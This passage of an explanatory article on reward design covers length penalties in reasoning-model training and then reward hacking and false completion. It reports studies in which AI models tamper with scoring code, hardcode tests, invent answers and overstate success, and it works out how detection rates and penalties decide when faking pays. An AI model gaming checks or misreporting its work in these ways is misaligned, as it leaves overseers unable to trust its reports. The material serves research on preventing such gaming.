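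Other designers have changed the shape of the penalty to suit their task. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) trains a model to write replies like those of human users, and uses the length of the real reply as the target. Replies within a tolerance band receive no penalty. Outside the band, the penalty grows linearly up to a cap, with a heavier weight for replies that are too short.

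### How well L1 kept to length

After 700 training steps with the two-sided reward, the average length of L1's answers to maths problems was within about 3% of the target. Answers that are too long and too short can cancel out in that average. The root-mean-square error, which counts misses in both directions, was 18%. On general-knowledge questions, which the model had not trained on, the average was off by about 40%.

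L1 was only about one percentage point less accurate than the same model trained without a length target. At budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, it also scored 20 to 25 points higher than S1, an earlier method that cuts the model off at the limit or inserts the word "Wait" to make it continue. S1 often stops in the middle of its reasoning, while a model that has learned to plan for a short answer can finish.

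The two-sided reward led to some wasted text, as expected from the 400-token example. L1-Max, which continued training from the two-sided version for 120 steps, matched or beat that version's accuracy with as few as half as many tokens. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes the same order of training, with about 300 steps on the two-sided reward to teach length control and about 100 on L1-Max to shorten answers where possible.

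Another 500 steps on the two-sided reward made the model adhere more closely to its length targets, reducing the root-mean-square error on maths from 18% to 10%, but accuracy fell slightly at the larger budgets. Aggarwal and Welleck think the model had become less likely to exceed the budget on hard problems.

They also show that a small token budget can lead to a wrong answer. When asked for 512 tokens on a problem about complex numbers, the model added 104,976 and 186,624 incorrectly and answered 625.6. When asked for 3,600 tokens, it added them correctly and gave the right answer, 540. This is a single chosen example, but words associated with checking and self-correction were about twice as frequent in long answers as in short ones.

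A model could also get around a limit on its reasoning by moving the reasoning into the final answer, if the penalty didn't count the final answer. L1's formula counts the whole output, so moving text would not lower the penalty. The ratio of reasoning to final answer stayed fairly stable across lengths.

### Fixed targets in a larger model

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) used the two-sided reward with the same α of 0.0003 on a 32-billion-parameter model. It replaced L1's continuous range of targets with a few fixed ones to make the task easier to learn. One run used targets of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, and the main run used five targets from 2,000 to 10,000.

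In both runs, the model got better at maths and programming, but it didn't learn to keep precisely to a target length. The length penalties fell much more slowly than in the team's trials with smaller models and were still falling when training ended. Jaghouar and colleagues conclude that the runs were too short.

With α fixed, the penalty for the same percentage miss also grows with the target. A 20% miss is penalized by 0.06 at a target of 1,000 tokens and by 0.6 at 10,000, the longest target. Missing that longest target by a third lowers the reward as much as getting the answer wrong. A designer who cares about percentage error would have to divide the miss by the target.

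The task reward was all-or-nothing, even for programs. The team gave no credit for passing only some of the tests because they feared the model would memorise public test cases.

### Paying for a summary close to the limit

A 30-word summary satisfies an instruction to write "within 100 words", but the user probably wanted something longer. Fujikoshi and Okadome tested four rewards for this problem in *A Comparative Study of Reward Functions* (2025). They trained two 1-billion-parameter models to summarise news articles under five kinds of length instruction: "exactly", "about", "within", "more than", and "between".

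The *threshold* reward is 1 if the summary's length is in the permitted range and 0 otherwise. The *plateau* reward deducts one point for each word the summary is above or below the range, and nothing if it is inside. The *linear* reward makes the same deduction and, for "within" and "more than" targets, also takes half a point from a permitted summary for each word beyond a 10% margin around the stated number. The *exponential* reward is similar to the linear one, but starts at 1 and decays towards zero, so very large misses don't dominate.

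The table shows results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 1,000 English articles. The last column is a quality score from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which wasn't given the requested length.

| Reward | In range | Average words outside range | "Within" limits kept | Quality out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 34.1% | 21.2 | 99.0% | 17.8 |
| Threshold | 49.9% | 9.9 | 95.5% | 17.7 |
| Plateau | 70.5% | 1.7 | 96.5% | 17.1 |
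| Linear | 59.6% | 2.4 | 56.5% | 17.0 |
| Exponential | 61.2% | 2.1 | 61.5% | 17.2 |

The threshold reward did worst of the four, which fits the earlier evidence on sparse rewards. It barely helped with "exactly" targets, where summaries had the right length 1% of the time and missed it by 25 words on average. The other three rewards reduced the average error to between 5.6 and 6.7 words.

As Fujikoshi and Okadome expected, the plateau reward left many summaries too short. Judging from the scores, summaries under "within" instructions averaged about 19 words below the tolerance band. The untrained model's were about 33 words below it, so the plateau reward didn't cause the shortness, but it gave no direct incentive to correct it.

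The linear and exponential rewards almost eliminated these short summaries, but the model then broke about four in ten of its "within" limits, because both rewards score a slightly long summary higher than a very short one. For a limit of 100 words, a 50-word summary loses 20 points under the linear reward, while a 105-word summary loses only 5. The exponential reward gives them 0.82 and 0.95. This is sensible if the limit is a rough guide, but not if the page has room for only 100 words. The average excess was only about two words, so a fixed penalty for any excess might have kept most summaries within the limit.

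On Gemma-3-1b-it, however, the exponential reward did slightly better than the plateau reward even on the share of summaries in range, 57.4% to 57.1%. Fujikoshi and Okadome trained each combination once, so a difference that small could easily be chance.

The rewards depended only on length, so they didn't encourage the model to keep the content accurate. In one case, the model met a 60-word limit with a 56-word summary of an article about a woman's death in a rafting accident. It invented her age and stated that her family was appealing against the verdict, when the article said that the four convicted men could appeal. Fujikoshi and Okadome found that trained models included more names and figures but were more prone to invent them. They read the summaries by hand and give no count of such errors, so we can't tell how much more frequent the errors became.

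### When shortening replaces solving

A reward for brevity alone sets no length at which the model should stop shortening its answers. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, tested rewards of the form R − λn, where R is the task reward and n is the answer's length. At every λ they tried, answers became much shorter and the task reward fell. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* also describes length penalties that made accuracy collapse abruptly, often early in training.

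GRPO helps explain why a smaller λ may not prevent this. Suppose all four answers to a hard problem are wrong, with lengths of 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 tokens. They differ only in length, so λ cancels out, as the penalty rate did with pass rates. The shortest answer gets an advantage of 1.34 whether λ is large or tiny. Training therefore teaches the model to give up sooner on problems it can't solve yet. L1's reward has the same additive form, but it falls if the model gives up so early that the answer is shorter than requested, which is probably why L1 didn't collapse.

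Some designers want the model to give up early on problems beyond its ability. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) penalizes a small model's wrong answers in proportion to their length. This saves computing time if the model can't solve the problem, but discourages it from trying longer on problems it could have learned to solve. *AALC* (2025) instead holds back the length term until accuracy on a separate set of problems approaches a target.

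Another solution is to apply the length penalty only to correct answers, so that the model learns nothing about length from a group of wrong answers. Li, Lou and colleagues show that this can still go wrong. They tested a method by Arora and Zanette, called "Efficiently" in the table, which penalises correct answers according to how many standard deviations their length is above the group's average. The table compares it with other rewards for a 1.5-billion-parameter model after 800 steps. AIME is a difficult maths competition, and MATH500 is an easier set of problems.

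| Method | AIME 2024 score | Tokens | MATH500 score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no length penalty | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
| Cut off at 4,000 tokens | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |
| Cut off at 8,000 tokens | 34.8 | 6,684 | 87.6 | 2,918 |
| Efficiently, weight 0.01 | 41.4 | 9,544 | 76.0 | 1,349 |
| Efficiently, weight 0.2 | 41.3 | 10,412 | 60.5 | 1,265 |
| Group-relative rescaling | 44.0 | 8,760 | 88.7 | 2,405 |

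A fixed cut-off did little harm on the easier problems but lowered scores on AIME by 6 to 8.5 points, because the model needed to write more there. Arora and Zanette's method did more harm on the easier problems than on AIME. In one example, the trained model had to rotate the number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees. It wrote a single line of working, skipped the necessary steps and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i.

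Li, Lou and colleagues blame the division by the standard deviation. The standard deviation of answer lengths may be 10 tokens on an easy problem and 1,000 on a hard one. At a penalty weight of 0.2, going from average length to one standard deviation above it lowers the reward for a correct answer by about 0.05 in both cases. The penalty per token is therefore a hundred times higher on the easy problem, so the model cuts steps on easy problems, where it has the fewest to spare.

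### Rescaling by average length

Their own method, group-relative reward rescaling, multiplies the task reward R by a factor that depends on the group's average length:

reward = R / (1 + α · length / average length)

At α = 0.33, a correct answer of average length earns 0.75, an answer half that length earns 0.86, and one twice that length earns 0.60. Hard problems have longer average answers, so they automatically get a larger length allowance. The formula also works for rewards between 0 and 1, where a rule that applied only to correct answers would need an arbitrary cut-off.

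On a 7-billion-parameter model, the method raised the AIME 2024 score from 52.4 to 60.1 and reduced the average answer from 13,213 tokens to 7,923. Ordinary GRPO reached 57.1 with 11,079 tokens. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, a model of the same size scored 41.6 with the method and 42.4 with GRPO, but the method used about 30% fewer tokens.

The experimenters then varied α on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and kept everything else the same.

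| α | AIME 2024 score | Tokens | MATH500 score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0 | 16,531 | 83.9 | 5,399 |
| 1.00 | 34.9 | 6,316 | 83.0 | 848 |
| 0.50 | 40.5 | 7,923 | 87.1 | 1,705 |
| 0.33 | 45.2 | 8,381 | 89.3 | 2,214 |
| 0.20 | 45.1 | 10,174 | 88.9 | 2,838 |
| 0.10 | 43.2 | 10,759 | 88.2 | 3,419 |

Token counts were equally accurate in all five runs, but the model trained with α = 1 scored more than 10 points lower on AIME than the one trained with α = 0.33, and slightly lower on MATH500 than before training. Exact measurement removes one source of error, but the designer still has to decide how much accuracy a saved token is worth.

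Multiplying by the task reward doesn't avoid that decision. The earlier choice was between 2,000 tokens with a 90% chance of success and 1,000 tokens with an 80% chance. In a group that averages 1,500 tokens, the shorter answer has the higher expected reward at α = 0.33 (0.66 versus 0.63), but the longer one does at α = 0.1 (0.79 versus 0.75).

Li, Lou and colleagues choose α with a short trial at the start of training. They look for the largest value at which a top-scoring answer of average length almost never falls below the group's average reward. They can't protect every correct answer this way, because if all the answers in a group are correct but differ in length, the longest must score below average however small α is. They therefore leave such groups out of training.

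The right weight also varies greatly between tasks. The experiments used 0.33 for maths and programming but 0.00133 for chat, where a reward model scores each answer on a continuous scale. Ordinary GRPO doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's chat answers from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, while the rescaled reward, even with that small weight, kept it at 1,178 and produced a slightly higher score on the same benchmark.

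## When the target cannot be reached: false completion

Some targets may be impossible to reach, unlike a length target, which a model can always meet by writing more or less. A flood may have cut off the village where two of the van's parcels are going, or a test may contain a mistake that makes every correct program fail. The agent can then do what is possible and accept the penalty for the rest, or it can make the rest look finished. For example, the agent could scan the two parcels as delivered and dump them by the road. This is *false completion*, a form of gaming in which the agent collects credit for work it hasn't done.

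### A simple model of the choice

Suppose the agent can honestly finish a share f of the task and receives partial credit, so honest work pays f. A fake pays 1 if it goes undetected and −K if a checker detects it, which happens with probability d. Faking then pays when

(1 − d) − dK > f

With K = 0 and d = 0.3, faking completion earns 0.7 on average. The van therefore does better by faking if it can deliver only six of its ten parcels (f = 0.6), but not if it can deliver eight (f = 0.8).

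This simple model assumes that faking takes no effort, that d and K stay fixed, and that training finds whichever option earns more reward. None of these assumptions is certain to hold, but the model does show how partial credit changes the incentive. Under an all-or-nothing reward, unfinished work earns 0, so with K = 0, faking has the higher expected reward if there is any chance of escaping detection. The table shows how likely detection has to be before faking no longer earns more on average.

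| Honest share f | All-or-nothing, K = 0 | Partial credit, K = 0 | All-or-nothing, K = 1 | Partial credit, K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100% | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 100% | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |

Raising the penalty rate λ to get difficult parcels delivered also strengthens the incentive to fake the impossible ones, unless the penalty for getting caught rises as well. Suppose the van can't deliver two parcels, the checker catches false scans 30% of the time, and the penalty for getting caught is 1 point. At λ = 0.1, the agent loses 0.2 points by reporting honestly and an average of 0.3 by faking, so honesty is better. At λ = 0.2, it loses 0.4 by reporting honestly and still an average of 0.3 by faking, so faking is better.

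### Small fakes

Partial credit also rewards faked passes that an all-or-nothing reward would not. Suppose a program legitimately passes six of its ten tests. The model could *special-case* a seventh by making the program recognize that test and return the expected answer without computing it. This raises the pass rate from 0.6 to 0.7, but an all-or-nothing reward would not change because three tests still fail.

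Whether faking one test is worth the risk depends on the penalty for being caught. If the program loses its whole reward, adding one special case raises expected reward only when the detection probability d is below about 14%, whereas faking all four missing tests raises it when d is below 40%. But a single special case in a long program may be much harder to spot. If the checker cancels only the credit for the faked test, the special case raises expected reward at any d below 100%.

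Small fakes can also lead to large ones. If each special case carries its own 5% risk of losing everything, the expected reward rises from 0.60 to 0.67, 0.72, 0.77 and 0.81 as the program fakes one, two, three and four tests. Training can therefore reinforce each added fake, just as it can reinforce each step of honest work. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the first three fakes earn nothing and the fourth raises the expected reward to 0.81. The incentive for a complete fake is stronger there, but the model has to find all four special cases at once by chance, which makes cheating harder to learn than it is with partial credit.

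### Capped and uncapped scores

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) provides some of the best-known evidence on cheating. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's o3 model on two collections of tasks. RE-Bench consists of AI research problems with open-ended scores, so a faster program can keep earning more. HCAST is a larger collection of mostly software tasks, in which no score can exceed 1 and many tasks are pass/fail.

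METR found cheating in 39 of 128 runs on RE-Bench (30.4%) and 8 of 1,087 on HCAST (0.7%). The cheating included tampering with the scoring code and finding a stored copy of the answer.

The simple model gives one possible reason for the gap. If a successful fake earns M instead of 1, faking is worthwhile when (1 − d)M − dK exceeds the honest reward. With d = 0.3 and K = 0, the expected reward is 0.7 for faking a score of 1 and 1.4 for faking a score of 2, so an agent that can honestly earn 0.8 has a reason to fake only the higher score. A shortfall penalty reaches zero at the target, which limits what an agent can gain by exaggerating.

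However, the two collections differ in other ways. METR points out that o3 could see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, which made it easier to bypass and may have given o3 the idea of doing so. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and they ran in different *scaffolding*, the software that lets a model use tools. METR also searched for cheating differently. On RE-Bench, it looked at unusually high scores, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where those scores had revealed cheating. On HCAST, it relied on another model to flag suspicious runs, and it thinks it may have missed some.

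The results for individual tasks also suggest that the type of score doesn't fully explain the cheating. All 39 cases on RE-Bench came from three tasks, where o3 cheated in 25%, 43% and 100% of runs. The eight cases on HCAST came from two groups of tasks, with a rate of 33% in each. Cheating was common on a few tasks with capped scores, while METR recorded none on several tasks with open-ended scores. Comparing the two benchmarks can't separate the effect of partial credit from that of all-or-nothing rewards, because HCAST contains both.

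o3 wasn't trained on these scores, either. METR thinks o3 learned the habit of cheating when similar behaviour earned reward in training. The model could apparently identify the behaviour as wrong. When METR asked whether one of its cheating plans followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten.

Instructions did little to stop the cheating. METR tried several prompts, with 20 runs each, on the task with the highest rate. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints the results. The model planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when asked not to cheat, and 95% when asked to use only methods that the designer had probably intended.

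Newer models still cheat. Rogero cites a METR report from May 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of MirrorCode, a programming benchmark. In June, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on METR's software tasks than any public model METR had evaluated in the same setup.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

METR had to search for cheating in tasks that an agent could also solve honestly. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made the search easier in *ImpossibleBench* by removing the honest solution. They took problems from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. The "one-off" version changes the expected answer in a single test, and the "conflicting" version adds a copy of a test with a different expected answer. They told the models to follow the instructions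 when the tests contradicted them, so a model could pass every test only by cheating.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench problems and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. An impossible target alone therefore doesn't lead to cheating. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, the rate depended heavily on the prompt. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of them when instructed to implement the function and pass all the tests, but on 1% when instructed to stop and explain any faulty test. On the conflicting SWE-bench problems, a looser prompt raised the rate only from 54% to 66%.

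The one-off problems show how much the scoring rule could matter. Suppose a problem has 20 tests and one of them is wrong. If the reward is the pass rate, a correct program scores 0.95, so cheating gains at most 0.05. If the reward is all-or-nothing, the same program scores 0 and cheating gains a full point. But Zhong and colleagues measured the behavior of already trained models and did not train them on either reward, so their results don't test whether the scoring rule affects cheating.

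They also tested other language models as monitors, which caught 86–89% of the cheating on the LiveCodeBench problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In the simple model, a detection rate of 42% is just enough to deter an agent that can earn 0.6 honestly, even with K = 0. If honest work earns nothing, K has to be above about 1.4 to deter cheating at the same detection rate.

That calculation treats the detection rate d as fixed, which is risky if the monitor's verdict becomes part of the reward. METR warns that penalizing detected cheating also rewards whatever cheating the monitor misses, so the model may learn to hide its cheating, which would lower d. METR suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring code and fixing those instead of punishing the model.

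Restricting access to the tests is another solution. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original problems. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those problems. Read-only access worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing the tests, but a model could still write a program that treated particular tests as special cases.

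### Cheating or best effort?

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems and let them read and edit most of the tests. Nine of the problems were nearly impossible because they were ambiguous. In one, many pairs of numbers were correct, but the test accepted only one arbitrary pair.

The table shows how often each agent hardcoded answers to tests and how often it wrote a *heuristic solution*, the researchers' term for a program that uses some structured method but doesn't solve the problem in general.

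| Agent | Hardcoded, 145 clear problems | Hardcoded, 9 ambiguous problems | Heuristic, clear problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 0.7% | 44.4% | 0.7% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | 2.1% | 33.3% | 20.7% |
| Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) | 0% | 22.2% | 0% |

The simple model predicts this increase on ambiguous problems when honest work earns little reward. But there were only nine problems, so each one changes the rate by 11 percentage points. Gabor and colleagues also say it is debatable what an agent should do when the tests reject correct answers.

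The heuristic solutions are harder to classify. Claude Code wrote one program that tried every possibility for small inputs and returned 0 for all large ones, because 0 was probably right in most of those tests. Gabor and colleagues consider such programs misaligned but not clear cases of cheating, since they might be the best an agent can do. Such a program is a useful partial result if it comes with a note about its limits, but without one it looks like a finished solution.

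A pass-rate reward would treat both versions alike. About 24 of Claude Code's 30 heuristic solutions failed at least one test that the agent could see. An all-or-nothing reward would have given these solutions nothing, while a pass-rate reward would have given them partial credit for every test they passed. This is the clearest sign in these results that partial credit could encourage small fakes, although EvilGenie, like ImpossibleBench, involved no training.

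### Harder tasks

An agent can have a reason to cheat even when the target is reachable. One with a 10% chance of winning a game honestly can gain much more from cheating than one with a 90% chance. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* by adding opportunities to cheat to Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle. An agent could open a hidden file with the solution or exploit a deliberate bug in the game's code, and the software automatically recorded either one.

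They made each puzzle harder in five steps, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. Across most of the five models and three games, cheating became more common at each step. Rogero cites a similar result from a 2026 benchmark by Kunvar Thaman, in which models that didn't cheat on standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions.

Other results fit the simple model less well. Roth and colleagues told some agents they would be rewarded for winning and punished for losing, and told others they would be replaced if they lost. A calculating agent should cheat more as the stakes rise, but these prompts had little effect, and the Claude and Gemini models cheated less. When agents played ten games of Wordle in a row and could remember earlier games, those that had cheated once almost always cheated again. Cheating may therefore depend as much on whether an agent has noticed an opportunity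 as on what it could gain.

### An honest way to stop

In the main version of ImpossibleBench, the agent could submit up to ten programs and received feedback on failed tests after each one. Compared with allowing a single submission, this raised the average cheating rate across all models on conflicting SWE-bench problems from 33% to 38%. Zhong and colleagues then let agents that found an error in the task flag it for a person, which ended the attempt immediately.

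The option to give up lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. It also slightly reduced the number of ordinary problems the models solved, presumably because they sometimes gave up on problems they could have finished.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested a similar option on a wider range of models. Two of their eight settings use faulty programming tests. In a third, an agent has to complete several written tasks and save the answers, but the file describing one task is empty. The scoring program checks only whether every task has an answer in the right format, and the agent has this information. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 invented a summary of an article that didn't exist.

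When the researchers told agents to skip any task they couldn't solve, the rate of invented answers fell to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for every other model. This instruction worked less well on the programming problems. On average across the three settings, it greatly reduced cheating by models from OpenAI and xAI, while the other models cheated about as much as before or slightly more.

Neither experiment rewarded stopping. The option to stop may have worked because it gave the agents an acceptable way to end the task, or because it made clear that the user would accept unfinished work. In training, a designer would also have to choose how much to reward stopping. If an honest report earns a reward of s, faking has a higher expected reward only when (1 − d) − dK exceeds s. Partial credit already reduces the incentive to fake somewhat, but it doesn't depend on whether the agent admits what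 is missing.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also include a setting with a numeric target. On the last day of the quarter, an agent has to record confirmed sales, but there aren't enough valid ones to reach its quota. It can find several ways to make up the difference in its emails, such as recording a colleague's sale as its own. This was one of the three settings with the most cheating on average. Explicitly telling the agent not to log invalid sales reduced the rate almost to zero, but a designer can do this only after thinking of the loophole.

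Agents also exaggerate in ordinary use. Rogero cites an August 2026 study in which Transluce, a research organization, examined records of real programming sessions. Transluce found that agents overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work at high rates. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case.

### The effect of training

To see whether reinforcement learning makes models cheat more, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, the second model was the first after further training in step-by-step reasoning, including reinforcement learning. This training raised the cheating rate in every pair, by 32% to 170% of its original value. The average increase was 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others.

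Some of this increase may come from greater skill, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough into a task to cheat. The researchers couldn't tell whether the training had rewarded cheating directly or had taught a style of reasoning that made cheating more likely. The comparison also doesn't show what part the scoring rule played.

No published experiment appears to vary partial credit alone while measuring how often a model fakes completion. The comparisons of pass-rate and all-or-nothing rewards described earlier counted correct programs but did not count faked ones. The nearest experiment changes the reward for an honest attempt relative to the reward for a bluff.

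Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, asked small language models whether a program was correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm. It could also answer "correct", which tests can never fully prove. The reward paid b for every answer of "correct" without checking it, and r for "buggy" with a valid example. On a buggy program, "correct" is therefore a bluff that always pays b. If the model's examples are valid with probability p, an honest attempt pays pr on average, so honesty should survive when

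pr / b > 1

This is the same comparison as in the simple model, with pr replacing the honest share f and b replacing the average reward for faking. If p is 0.7 and the reward for bluffing is 1, the reward for a valid example has to be more than about 1.43.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on programs, logic puzzles and school mathematics. They used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because dividing by it would move the threshold. The model ended up bluffing almost all the time in most runs with a ratio well below 1, but in no run with a ratio above 1.

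Just below the threshold, the result depended on whether the model could improve in time. On one set of logic puzzles with a ratio of 0.95, all four runs fell to between 6% and 48% honest answers, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. The success rate of the model's honest attempts rose from 77% to about 86% during training, which pushed the ratio above 1. In a control experiment, the reward for an honest answer was random but had the same average at the start, so getting better at the task earned no extra reward. Every control run that started below the threshold collapsed into bluffing.

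This suggests a way to train on difficult tasks. In three runs on harder puzzles, the researchers first rewarded only answers with valid proof, which raised the success rate from 66% to 77%. They then switched to a reward that made bluffing more attractive. The models stayed at least 67% honest, whereas models trained on the second reward from the start fell to 4–15% honesty and ended at 20–47%.

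The reward for honest attempts can also be set too high. With a ratio of 3, two models learned to call about half of all correct programs buggy. If a designer rewards stopping, stopping can become the easy option. In the mathematics experiment, the model received 0 for saying "I don't know", 1 for a correct answer and −λ for a wrong one. It was right about 70% of the time, so answering had a positive average reward only if λ was below about 2.3. When λ was about 9, the model learned to say "I don't know" even to problems it could solve.

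These experiments used models with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and many of the results are based on a single run. Bottman and Oblomkov also chose to reward unchecked answers to study bluffing. But they note that partial credit can create the same incentive by accident, for example if it rewards a correctly formatted counterexample even when the checker rejects it.

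## How these failures compare with other reward failures

A van that dumps parcels by the road after scanning them and a van that drives off the map both avoid the penalty for undelivered parcels, but they need different repairs. Better checking would catch the false scans and do nothing about the early exit. Four questions help a designer find the right repair:

- Does the measure track the task? If a scan counts as a delivery wherever the parcel ends up, the designer needs a better measure.
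- Can the same progress be paid twice? If so, a setback has to cost as much as the progress earned, or each stage has to pay only once.
- Can the agent escape the charge while the work is unfinished? If so, the charge has to continue after the agent leaves, or leaving has to cost more.
- Can one part of the task replace another? If so, missing an essential part has to reduce the credit for the other parts.

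The table applies these questions to the failures described so far and to five cases described below.

| Failure | Poor measure | Paid twice | Escapable charge | Replaceable parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving early to stop a per-step penalty | No | No | Yes | No |
| Progress loops, like the circling bicycle | No | Yes | No | No |
| Stalling at a wall | Yes | No | No | No |
| Compensation on a checklist | No | No | No | Yes |
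| False completion | Yes | No | No | No |
| Racing boat circles for points | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Robot flips a block instead of stacking it | Yes | No | No | No |
| Traffic controller stops cars from merging | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Model pads an explanation with irrelevant reasons | Yes | No | No | No |
| Model copies a wrong answer from a hint | Yes | No | No | No |

The table omits the case where a van leaves four parcels behind because the penalty rate is too low. All four answers can be "no" in that case, and the designer only has to change the rate to fix it.

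### The boat that never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, although most people would take the goal to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. The researchers assumed that a high score would reflect good racing, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

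The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each circuit so that the targets had just reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but still scored 20% higher, on average, than human players.

The reward had two separate flaws. The agent got reward for hitting targets whether or not it finished, and it could hit the same three targets for reward repeatedly. If each target had given reward only once, the agent would have had to leave the lagoon to get more, but it would still have had no reason to cross the finish line.

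Suppose the designer replaces the points for hitting targets with a penalty of 1 for each metre of the course left at the end. Circling in the lagoon then earns nothing, and the total reward can't grow without limit, because a shortfall penalty is zero at best. If the designer adds the penalty but keeps the target points, the boat can still gain by circling. On a 2,000-metre course, the penalty subtracts at most 2,000 points, and if each circuit of the lagoon earns 30, the boat makes that up in 67 circuits.

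The new penalty could also fail in ways described earlier. If the designer applies it at every step and a crash ends the race, the boat may do best by crashing at once. If the start and finish share a line and the designer measures straight-line distance, the boat has no shortfall before it moves.

Krakovna and colleagues treat the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it wasn't potential-based. OpenAI describes the points as the game's own score, which the researchers had mistaken for a measure of racing. On the first account, a designer can remove the shaping reward and go back to the reward for finishing, but on the second, the faulty score is the only reward and the designer needs to write a new one. OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations or from human judgements of the agent's attempts, which would avoid some of that work.

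Krakovna and colleagues also describe a robot that was supposed to put a red block on top of a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead. A penalty for the missing height would have had the same flaw, because flipping the block would also have removed the penalty.

### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues give a formal test in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They call a proxy *hackable* if some change of policy raises the average return under the proxy and lowers it under the true reward. With J for average return, this means that there are two policies, π and π′, with

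J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Partial credit is hackable if the designer wants all ten parcels delivered and has no use for fewer:

| Policy | Partial credit | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver six parcels every day | 0.6 | 0 |
| Deliver all ten on half the days and none on the others | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Switching from the gamble to the reliable six raises partial credit but reduces the true reward to zero. Proportional and squared shortfall penalties also rank the reliable six above the gamble. A fixed penalty for any shortfall ranks them correctly, because it equals the all-or-nothing reward minus a constant. With groceries, however, partial credit is the true reward.

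The two rewards rank the van's options differently only because the van can gamble. Suppose it had to pick a number of parcels and deliver exactly that many every day. Delivering more would then always raise partial credit and never lower the all-or-nothing reward, so partial credit would be unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent chooses from a finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, every true reward has some unhackable proxy that isn't just a copy of it and doesn't score all policies equally. They also prove that if the agent can randomise its actions freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score.

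Considering only policies that score well under the proxy doesn't solve the problem. A policy that delivers nine of ten parcels every day earns 0.9 in partial credit but never completes the task. It scores slightly higher than a policy that delivers all ten on 89% of days and none on the rest, which averages 0.89.

A designer can sometimes safely leave things out of the reward when the set of policies is limited. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean. If all three matter equally, rewarding it for only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but rewarding it for only the attic is hackable because cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

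Equal rewards can fail too. If the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 3, a robot rewarded equally for each room scores higher by cleaning the attic and bedroom than by cleaning only the kitchen, even though those two rooms are worth only 2.5 together. Even on a checklist this short, cleaning less important rooms can compensate in the score for skipping a more important one.

Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy doesn't always lead to hacking. They call a proxy hackable if any bad change of policy exists, regardless of how likely training is to find it or how much harm it would do. An unhackable reward can also fail in training, as the straight-line potential did in the lava world.

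### Abrupt changes in more capable agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how often reward hacking happens. They built four simulated environments with nine proxy rewards and varied the agents' capability by changing their model size, action precision, observation noise and training time. Five of the nine proxies led to hacking. In four cases, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly once it became capable enough, and the true reward dropped sharply.

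One proxy in a traffic simulation rewarded a high average speed instead of short journeys. Larger models learned to stop cars from merging onto the highway. Traffic already on the highway kept moving fast enough to offset the stationary cars in the average.

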